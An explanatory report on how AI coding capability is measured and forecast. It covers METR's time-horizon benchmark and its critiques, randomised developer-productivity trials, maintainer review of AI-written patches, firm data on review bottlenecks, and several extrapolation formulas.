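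METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page on 8 May, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without an estimate. METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models, because an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and staff can't test everything. A forecast of "the longest horizon on METR's page by 1 June" is therefore partly a forecast of which models METR will have time to measure, and with which tasks.

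The longer TH2 tasks should help, because agents can fail at them. But they also make it harder to measure how long tasks take people, because few people will spend a week on a test task, and even fewer will do so several times to produce an average.

### Is a longer task a harder task?

METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an agent rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is the same size of step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, or spline, which could bend but not fall:

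log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The function f converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for an agent, and α is the agent's ability. All 26 agents share the same f and β. In the fuller model, a task can also be easier or harder than its length suggests, and tasks from the same family tend to deviate in the same direction.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for an agent. A small improvement could therefore take a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, while the next tenfold increase would need a much larger improvement.

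To check that they hadn't fitted noise, Nguyen and Fithian left out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the agents' results on them. Their models predicted these results better than the straight-line model on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement was for agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these agents' new horizons were outside METR's 95% intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian's next result suggests that the flat stretch doesn't undermine METR's trend, even though several models of 2023 and 2024 had horizons in it. When they plotted each agent's ability α by release date, without converting it into time, the graph looked almost identical to METR's. They explain that METR's straight line uses an agent's results on tasks of every length, so a local flat stretch barely affects it. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and METR's graph may show growing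 ability well even if its time scale is somewhat inaccurate.

Nguyen and Fithian are more worried about tasks longer than 30 hours, the length of the longest ones they studied. There is no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising with length in the same way beyond that point. If tasks of 40 to 200 hours are long mostly because they contain many routine steps, difficulty could barely rise over that range, and the length of tasks agents can finish could grow quickly. If they require planning that shorter tasks don't, that length could grow more slowly even while the models improve as fast as before. Researchers can check this for TH2 by plotting the difficulty of each new task against its length, as Nguyen and Fithian did for the old set.

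### The case against the graph

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that people put too much weight on METR's results. The AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and people share screenshots of the graph as evidence that AI will soon replace many office workers. A follow-up by the same writer lists three faults in METR's benchmark and others like it: many of the human completion times are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily for this kind of test.

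METR concedes much of the first point. In version 1.1, 29% of tasks had no valid human timing, and the share was highest among the long tasks that matter most for new models.

METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, which often has no automatic test and depends on other people. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But their performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves, and Kwa and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that progress is confined to tidy puzzles, though even the messier tasks had to be ones that could be scored automatically.

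METR also points to follow-up research that found similar exponential growth in other domains, with very different horizons. Transformer's critic replies that these other benchmarks have the same faults, often in a worse form, so their agreement proves little. The objection is fair, because shared faults could bias all the benchmarks in the same way. Training for the tests is the hardest fault to rule out. METR keeps some tasks private and uses only providers that promise not to store them, which makes it harder for models to memorise answers. But it can't prevent companies from concentrating their training on short, automatically checkable programming problems, and progress on those may be faster than progress in general.

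Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the graph with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the companies. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons instead of using METR's own measurements of them, which adds another source of error. METR also found that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as staff who know the code, which could explain a large share of the gap if the companies' figures are based on such staff. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This is more troubling for forecasters because it casts doubt on the rate of growth as well as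 the number of hours, though four months of data from one company are not conclusive.

### The level and the slope

The slope of METR's trend is more reliable for forecasting than the level of any one horizon, mainly because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope. If METR's timings made every task look twice as long as it is, every horizon would double, and the whole line on the logarithmic graph would move up by the same amount. Even a tenfold error in every horizon would shift the date at which agents reach a given task length by slightly less than two years, because it equals about 3.3 doublings at 207 days each.

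*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how well that trend holds up. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, even when it comes from one or two attempts or from a guess. The reanalysis, published with its code in late November, included the uncertainty in those times when estimating the horizons and the trend. It also accounted for people who tried a task and failed. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

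Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an agent with a stated horizon of 12 hours might have a true horizon of 5 or 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

METR's estimates of o3's time horizon range from 78 to 121 minutes. Its revised paper put the horizon at about 110 minutes, and the tables released with version 1.1 list it at 94 minutes with the old tasks and 121 with the new ones. When METR ran the old tasks on its new testing software, it got 78 minutes. These estimates fall within one another's uncertainty intervals, but a forecaster who took the baseline from one version and checked the outcome against another could still be wrong by half a doubling because of the switch alone.

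Errors that grow or shrink with task length change the slope. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, for example, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the SWE-bench time estimates, which assume an engineer who already knows the code, are too low, particularly for the easy problems. That would make the weaker models' horizons too short and so exaggerate the growth.

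METR's own timings could have a similar bias in the opposite direction. ErnestScribbler points out that if stronger people did the harder tasks, the measured times for long tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. Testing this would require data on who did which task. A related risk is that the guessed times for the longest tasks are wrong, which would affect new models most.

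The slope is also robust only as a description of past data. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four statistical models to the version 1.1 data, each with a different growth path. The models matched the existing results about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. METR has found that a simple exponential fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date), but that fit can't rule out a change in the trend next year. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot* notes that the exponential trend also holds when other curves replace the logistic curve relating success to task length, but that concerns how each horizon is calculated, not how horizons will change.

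These disagreements are manageable for forecasts of up to a year. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time of models since 2023 implies growth of 2.2 to 3.3 times in six months and 4.8 to 10.6 times in twelve. A forecaster can apply those factors to a baseline from the same version of the benchmark, then widen the range to allow for noise in the baseline and a possible break in the trend. The result is a forecast of what METR will publish, and converting it into hours of a particular team's work would require that team's own timings.

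## How much of the measured progress reaches working developers?

Working developers gain less from agentic coding tools than benchmark scores and time horizons suggest, though nobody has a good measurement of the gap in late 2026. The best experiment tested tools from early 2025. METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, but by then many developers were unwilling to work without AI. The other evidence comes from project maintainers, company records and staff surveys, which measure slightly different things.

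### The slowdown of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's randomised trial of the AI tools available between February and June 2025. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers chose the tasks, which typically took two hours each. They described each task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

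Earlier studies had found that AI made developers more productive, but many of them used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server, or counted lines of code and pull requests. Those counts can rise without any more work getting done, because AI may write longer code or people may split a change into smaller pieces. METR avoided this by fixing the tasks before the coin flip and comparing the time they took:

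S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so uplift was 1/1.19, or 0.84x. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of the factors were specific to this setting, where developers worked on mature projects that they knew very well and that had high standards. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The researchers warn against applying the slowdown to other settings or later models, and it is now mostly of historical interest. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant because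 much of the newer evidence consists of people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

### A follow-up that developers avoided

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had also been in the first. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The table gives confidence intervals in brackets and converts the changes in time into uplift.

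| Developers | Tools | Change in time | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x |
| Ten of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x |

Both new intervals include zero, so the raw data don't rule out that AI made no difference. METR still thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these estimates, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were the most likely to be missing from the data.

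Some developers declined to take part in METR's trial because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take ten hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with an agent. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, an uplift of 1.2x. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, METR measures no uplift.

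METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the inconvenience. Some developers didn't finish tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none. Others had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

The effect of the missing tasks and people is uncertain. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speedups of about 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer. Using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, it estimated 20% overall. That suggests a moderate correction, but no reanalysis can measure the speedup for people who never signed up. METR considers its data only very weak evidence about the size of the increase since early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more definite about the direction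 and describes the speedup from recent models as material.

### Patches that pass the tests and fail the review

The slowdown in the first trial surprised people partly because the best models of the time could already solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. But a project might reject a patch that passes a benchmark's tests. In March, METR (2026) tested this by asking four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers weren't told which patches were by AI and which by people, and they judged them much as they would any other contribution. METR's main analysis leaves out the 31 AI patches that had failed the tests.

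Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem, and others broke something else. Many worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Newer Claude models made fewer serious errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote considerably lower-quality code than the Claude models.

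Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon on these problems was about 50 minutes by the tests' standard and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' standard. For GPT-5, the figures were 39 minutes and 2 minutes. These estimates are rough because METR had to extrapolate beyond the narrow range of task lengths in SWE-bench. The gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about 2.6 doublings. If both horizons doubled every 131 days, METR's January estimate for recent models, agents would reach a given task length by the maintainers' standard about 11 months after reaching it by the tests' standard.

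The share of patches that maintainers would merge rose by about 10 percentage points a year less than the share that passed the tests. That difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. METR's data therefore can't show whether the gap between the two shares was widening.

The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

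### More code and longer queues

If agents write more code and a person has to check it, the checking may become the slow part. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for this effect in the records of Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The August version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code submissions and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) relays the Ars Technica report that made the study widely known in October.

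Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms after they adopted AI tools with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them. This comparison assumes that, without the tools, both groups would have changed in the same way. To measure finished work, they counted issues resolved in Jira, a task-tracking program, because a firm resolves an issue only once the code is in use. They also counted completed projects and features.

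Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November with data up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the new results, and the table shows them beside the old ones.

| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Not significant; more than +12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline |

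These are averages for whole firms, including people who rarely use the tools, so an active user's gain may be larger. In the August version, Chen and Stratton also checked whether firms were resolving bigger issues than before, which a simple count would not show, and found no sign that they were.

Much of the extra code had to wait for review. In the November version, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56%. Pull requests waited longer for a reviewer, reviews took longer, and reviewers left 39% more comments per change. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms reduced the labour spent on coding by 23% and increased the labour spent on review by 43%. Hiring more reviewers might not help much, because people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews.

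Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without reading it properly, but withdrew the claim after seeing these figures. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so the slower reviews were apparently catching faults. However, the data don't cover outages, and firms that pay for such analytics may be more disciplined than most.

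A study of public code repositories and app stores had a similar result. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that developers with AI tools wrote much more code than their peers, but their releases of new software rose by less. According to Quartz (2026), the gap between code written and software released widened with each generation of tools. The study excludes software that companies write for internal use and covers only the first months after agents became widely available.

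### What Anthropic's staff report

Surveys inside Anthropic give a far higher estimate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that employees' estimates of their coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The 4x figure is the geometric mean of answers to an April 2026 survey.

Part of the difference could be real. Anthropic's staff are skilled users with early access to the company's models, and they had newer tools than the developers in METR's follow-up. But there are good reasons to think Anthropic's figure is too high. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which is an uplift of 1.25x. Anthropic's staff reported the same uplift at the start of the seven months. The measured uplift for METR's developers was 0.84x, so a survey result of 1.25x is compatible with a tool that slows people down.

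In May, METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report and found that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the granularity and framing of its questions, and said that in its own experience it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Even an accurate estimate of coding uplift can be misread, because developers do much besides writing code. Suppose writing code takes half of a developer's day and agents make it four times as fast. A day's work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of a day, an overall uplift of 1.6x. Even infinitely fast coding would give an overall uplift of only 2x. Anthropic's code output rose a great deal in 2026, but Kwa, who works at METR, argues that when code takes less effort to produce, people try ideas they would previously have skipped,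 so the amount of code grows much faster than useful research does. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling.

Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift. In August, Kokotajlo's own estimate of current uplift was 2x, half the survey figure. Lifland and colleagues argue that the growth in reported uplift is informative unless the exaggeration has grown too. If staff always overstated their uplift by the same factor, the rise from 1.25x to 4x would still be a real 3.2-fold increase. It is hard to know whether the factor stays the same, because someone who hasn't written a feature by hand for six months has a weaker basis for guessing how long it would take.

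An outside assessment could settle some of this. The most detailed one so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), draws on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Newsroom America describes its finding as a possible doubling in the speed of AI progress at the company. This differs from coding uplift, since progress also depends on computing power and on choosing the right experiments. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could be read in several ways.

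### Work that is easy to check

Agents do best on tasks where a computer can check whether they have succeeded. By mid-2026, METR (2026) had found that agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. Its examples are rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws and making code run faster. Agents were significantly weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement.

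METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, Newsroom America reports, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move to such tasks but said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

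Reinforcement learning is the usual explanation for why models improve faster at coding than at choosing research directions. In this form of training, a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Tests can score thousands of coding attempts quickly and cheaply. A choice of research direction may take months to evaluate, and experts may never agree on whether it was good, so the model gets few scores to learn from, and many of them are unreliable.

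Epoch AI's findings fit this pattern. The three measures on which it saw AI progress speed up mostly covered programming and mathematics, which the companies had targeted and where software can check the answers. It saw no speedup on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without external tools, which is a setup that recent training had not focused on. However, Epoch AI had too little data to be confident there was none.

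In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. Both points apply to coding. A test can show that a patch works today but usually can't show that the next developer will understand it, which is a large part of what a maintainer judges. The firm also needs someone with time to read the patch, however good it is.

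### A delay or a limit?

Todd (2026) disagrees with the first part in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, arguing that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. Todd puts AI only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. In one benchmark, for example, models score more than a thousand conceptual arguments, and researchers compare the results with experts' scores. Models have improved steadily on it for three years and would match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the current trend continues. Another benchmark measures research taste by how little computing a model's experiments need to reach a given result, and progress on it sped up around the start of 2026.

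Todd's explanation is that verifiability is a matter of degree. The same training methods work more slowly on tasks that are harder to check, and some of what models learn from easy-to-check tasks carries over. FrontierCode's style criteria are a small example from coding, since a language model judges them and model developers could train on similar criteria. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Benchmarks are a poor guide to progress on tasks where people can't agree what a good answer is, because every benchmark task has an agreed way of scoring it.

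The queue for review is a separate problem, and better models could make it shorter or longer. Patches with fewer faults take less time to check, and Eastwood reports that researchers who studied software releases expect improving AI to ease the bottlenecks. But agents that write more code also add to the queue. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's data, 79% of firms already had AI tools for reviewing code, yet people still did most of the reviewing. In their simulation, software output rises 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays as fast as it is now, but rises 341% if review speeds up as quickly as coding.

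Chen and Stratton's updated estimates are among the best evidence on whether the gap is closing. In the earlier version, the estimated rise in resolved issues was statistically insignificant, and the data ruled out a rise of 12%. The later version put the rise at 13.7%, which looks like a delay coming to an end. But the estimated rise in lines of code also grew, from 30% to 44%, so it isn't clear that a larger share of the extra code was becoming finished work. The sample of firms had also changed. If the gap is a delay, firms that adopted agents early should pull ahead in finished work as they gain experience, and changes should start to spend less time in review. If it is a limit, the amount of code will keep growing while finished work stays roughly level.

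On code quality, METR could repeat its maintainer study with models from 2026, preferably on new issues whose fixes the models can't have seen in training. If the gap is a delay, the acceptance rate should rise to where the test scores were about a year earlier, but if it is a limit, the acceptance rate should level off while the test scores keep rising. Naam reports slow growth in OpenAI's internal time horizon, which would fit a limit, but the data cover only four months. Repeating METR's evaluation-design task with each new generation of models could also help, since a single result of zero doesn't show how fast models are improving.

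A new randomised trial would be the most direct test of uplift, if developers will agree to one. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade people to work without AI for a while. It could also give everyone the same tasks, so that nobody can hold back the ones that suit AI best. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also stop people from picking tasks, but it would take more developers to detect the same effect, and those who rely on AI most would be even less likely to volunteer.

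## By what methods are coding capabilities extrapolated?

Most forecasts of coding capability extend a past trend. Forecasters usually extend time horizons with an exponential curve and benchmark scores with an S-curve. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has also had a formula for uplift. Some forecasters also pool the judgement of many people or, more recently, of AI systems.

### Doubling at a constant rate

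The simplest method assumes that a quantity keeps doubling in the same amount of time:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the baseline, t is the time since the baseline date and d is the doubling time. The formula suits time horizons because they have no ceiling, but it can't work for long on a percentage.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows how much a forecast depends on the doubling time, d. METR first estimated the model's horizon at 137 minutes, and the published doubling time was 207 days. Those figures give a forecast of about 4.2 hours six months later. The figures METR published in January 2026 (214 minutes and 131 days) give 9.3 hours. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours. The second calculation uses information nobody had in August, so it isn't a fair test of the method, but the first shows that a correct formula can give a poor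 forecast.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) question whether the growth is exponential. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was on 6 June 2025. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the S-curve because it has an extra parameter. METR also fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10% error counts equally at two minutes and at two hours, whereas errors in raw time come almost entirely from the few longest horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable, and they don't offer theirs as a forecast.

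This S-curve would have failed quickly as a forecast. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, so one with an inflection point in mid-2025 implies a ceiling of about twice the horizon at that time. On METR's original tasks, o3 and GPT-5 had horizons of 94 and 137 minutes around then, which puts the ceiling between about three and five hours. The paper is dated 9 February 2026, and METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon that same month. Even the lower end of the corrected interval for that estimate, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

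A second argument in the paper is stronger. Ge and colleagues model the horizon as the product of the base model's ability and the reasoning ability that companies began to train into models with o1 in late 2024. Each ability follows its own S-curve. If one starts to climb as the other flattens, their product can look exponential for years. Their fit puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. On this view, extending the exponential assumes that another new technique will arrive in time. METR's November 2026 update found no slowdown, but it came only five months after the estimated inflection point for reasoning. Extending the exponential seems reasonable for six months but riskier for several years.

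### From release date to rating to score

Forecasting a benchmark score requires a curve that levels off. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (February 2025) published a method for this that first predicts a model's general rating from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating.

The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. For models that set a new record, the rating z rises with the release date in a nearly straight line:

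z = k × date + m

The score y, as a share between 0 and 1, then follows an S-curve:

y = 1/(1 + e^−(r × z + s))

Fitting the curves to past models gives the values of k, m, r and s. The second equation is another form of the log-odds formula, because it makes ln(y/(1−y)) equal to r × z + s.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives an S-curve in the release date, the same kind of curve a forecaster would get by fitting scores directly to dates without ratings. The two-step version can do better only because it uses more data. The straight line is fitted only to the few record-setting models, but Pimpale and colleagues fitted the S-curve to every model with a rating and a score, because they expected the relationship between rating and score to be the same for weaker models.

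To test six ways of predicting a score, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They predicted each group after the first by fitting the equations to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for frontier models, where an error of 0.095 means about 9.5 percentage points.

| Route to the score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
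|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through the Arena rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

PC-1, a single number that summarises a model's results on several benchmarks, gave the smallest errors. Pimpale and colleagues still chose the Arena rating because almost every frontier model has one, while many lack the benchmark results that PC-1 requires. They based their forecasts on release dates because companies no longer disclose how much compute they used to train most frontier models.

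The method was tested on an easier task than the one it was used for. The six benchmarks in the test mostly score models' answers to questions, with no agent loop, and some of the predictions looked only two months ahead. The test also included few frontier models, so the gap between 0.095 and 0.125 could partly be due to chance.

### How the forecasts for January 2026 turned out

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks for agents, Cybench and RE-Bench. Cybench consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity contests, and RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine learning research problems. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 means the agent made no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 means it matched a human expert.

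The researchers made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For the low-elicitation forecast, they ran models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped each attempt after 50 messages. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best published results. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in their scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

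| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecasts are the right ones to compare with the best published scores. They were 6 points too high for SWE-bench and 16 points too low for Cybench. The Cybench forecast was also worse in log-odds, with an error of 0.85 compared with 0.46 for SWE-bench.

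Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low, because most of their data came from before models learned to reason at length. This fits the Cybench result. They also noticed that developers had put much less effort into scaffolds for Cybench than for SWE-bench, which left more room for improvement. Their curve for SWE-bench Verified assumed that a perfect score was possible. The forecast of 87% happens to equal the share of problems that at least one model had solved in Epoch AI's runs, so no single model was likely to reach it.

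RE-Bench shows the largest gap between forecast and result, but some of that gap comes from differences in elicitation and from missing tasks. The low-elicitation forecast of 0.73 was based on METR runs that involved little effort to get the best performance from each model. The result of 1.13 was the best available score, which Gemini 3 Pro achieved on five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues also estimated when agents would match the human expert. Their best guess was December 2026, about a year too late. Their 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, included the correct date but was too wide to be useful for planning.

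### A capability scale instead of a rating

Arena ratings measure which answers people like, and are meaningful only relative to the other models rated at the time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On this scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

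The scale can also be converted into time horizons. Ho and colleagues compared the capability C of the models that METR had tested with their horizons and found this relationship:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula for converting capability into horizon explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, which gives a horizon of about three hours. At 0.55 units a year, the frontier would reach 3.34 by November 2026, 15 months after GPT-5's release, which gives a horizon of 38 hours. The ends of the interval for the growth rate give 24 and 66 hours. The 38-hour estimate agrees well with the November report that agents could finish tasks of about a working week. But "about a working week" is imprecise, and METR had changed its tasks twice since the data that Ho and colleagues used, so the close match may be partly luck.

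The conversion worked worst for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark whose scores alone predicted time horizons less accurately than assigning every model the average horizon. The general scale also predicted SWE-bench scores poorly, overestimating Gemini 2.0 Flash and underestimating Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code than Google had. Forecasts of coding scores from general capability can therefore be off by several points, depending on which company releases the next leading model.

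### Extending uplift

The AI Futures Project introduced its uplift model in August 2026. Lifland and colleagues assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

A tool that makes no difference has an uplift of 1x, so subtracting 1 leaves only the speed that AI adds. Kokotajlo's estimates in August were a current uplift of 2x and a doubling time of five months:

- After six months: 1 + 1 × 2^(6/5) = 3.3x
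- After twelve months: 1 + 1 × 2^(12/5) = 6.3x

These figures are for coding at the leading AI companies, not for software developers in general.

The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported speedup rose from 1.25x to 4x over seven months. The added speed (the multiplier minus one) therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey came after Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly to give weight to other researchers' impression that progress was slower.

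Defensible inputs can give very different answers. With a baseline of 1.2x, close to METR's raw result for the developers who returned for its second trial, and the same five-month doubling time, uplift after a year is 2.1x. With the survey's 4x and a doubling time of 3.5 months, it is about 33x. The formula doesn't reduce that uncertainty, but it shows that measuring present uplift well would improve the forecast more than any refinement of the curve.

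### Three ways to date the same milestone

The AI Futures Project developed the formula to estimate when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo guessed that this corresponds to an uplift of 20x, which the formula projects for May 2028. The group also forecasts the date from time horizons and from revenue. Each forecast needs a trend and a guess about the level that corresponds to an Automated Coder.

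Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, but nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project reported that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by more than six months. Forecasters also disagree about whether the doubling time will keep shrinking, which matters a great deal because the required horizon is so far above current ones.

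To forecast revenue, the group used the leading company's annualised revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Linking revenue to capability instead of time lets the forecast change if AI progress speeds up or slows down. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected growth to slow, and its median estimates of the current rate were fivefold to sevenfold a year.

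Lifland and colleagues gave uplift the most weight because the level that corresponds to the milestone is clearest for uplift. They were surprised that all three versions gave similar dates, and found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the inputs were independent, but the same few people guessed the required uplift, horizon and revenue, and they concede that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own inputs for it.

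By November the group had replaced these forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the dates earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. A forecast six to twelve months ahead is simpler if it leaves out the milestone and predicts the horizon, the revenue or the uplift directly.

### Pooling human judgement

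A person can consider things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a rumoured release or a faulty benchmark. Pooling many people's forecasts, usually by taking the median, cancels some of their individual mistakes but not the ones most of them share.

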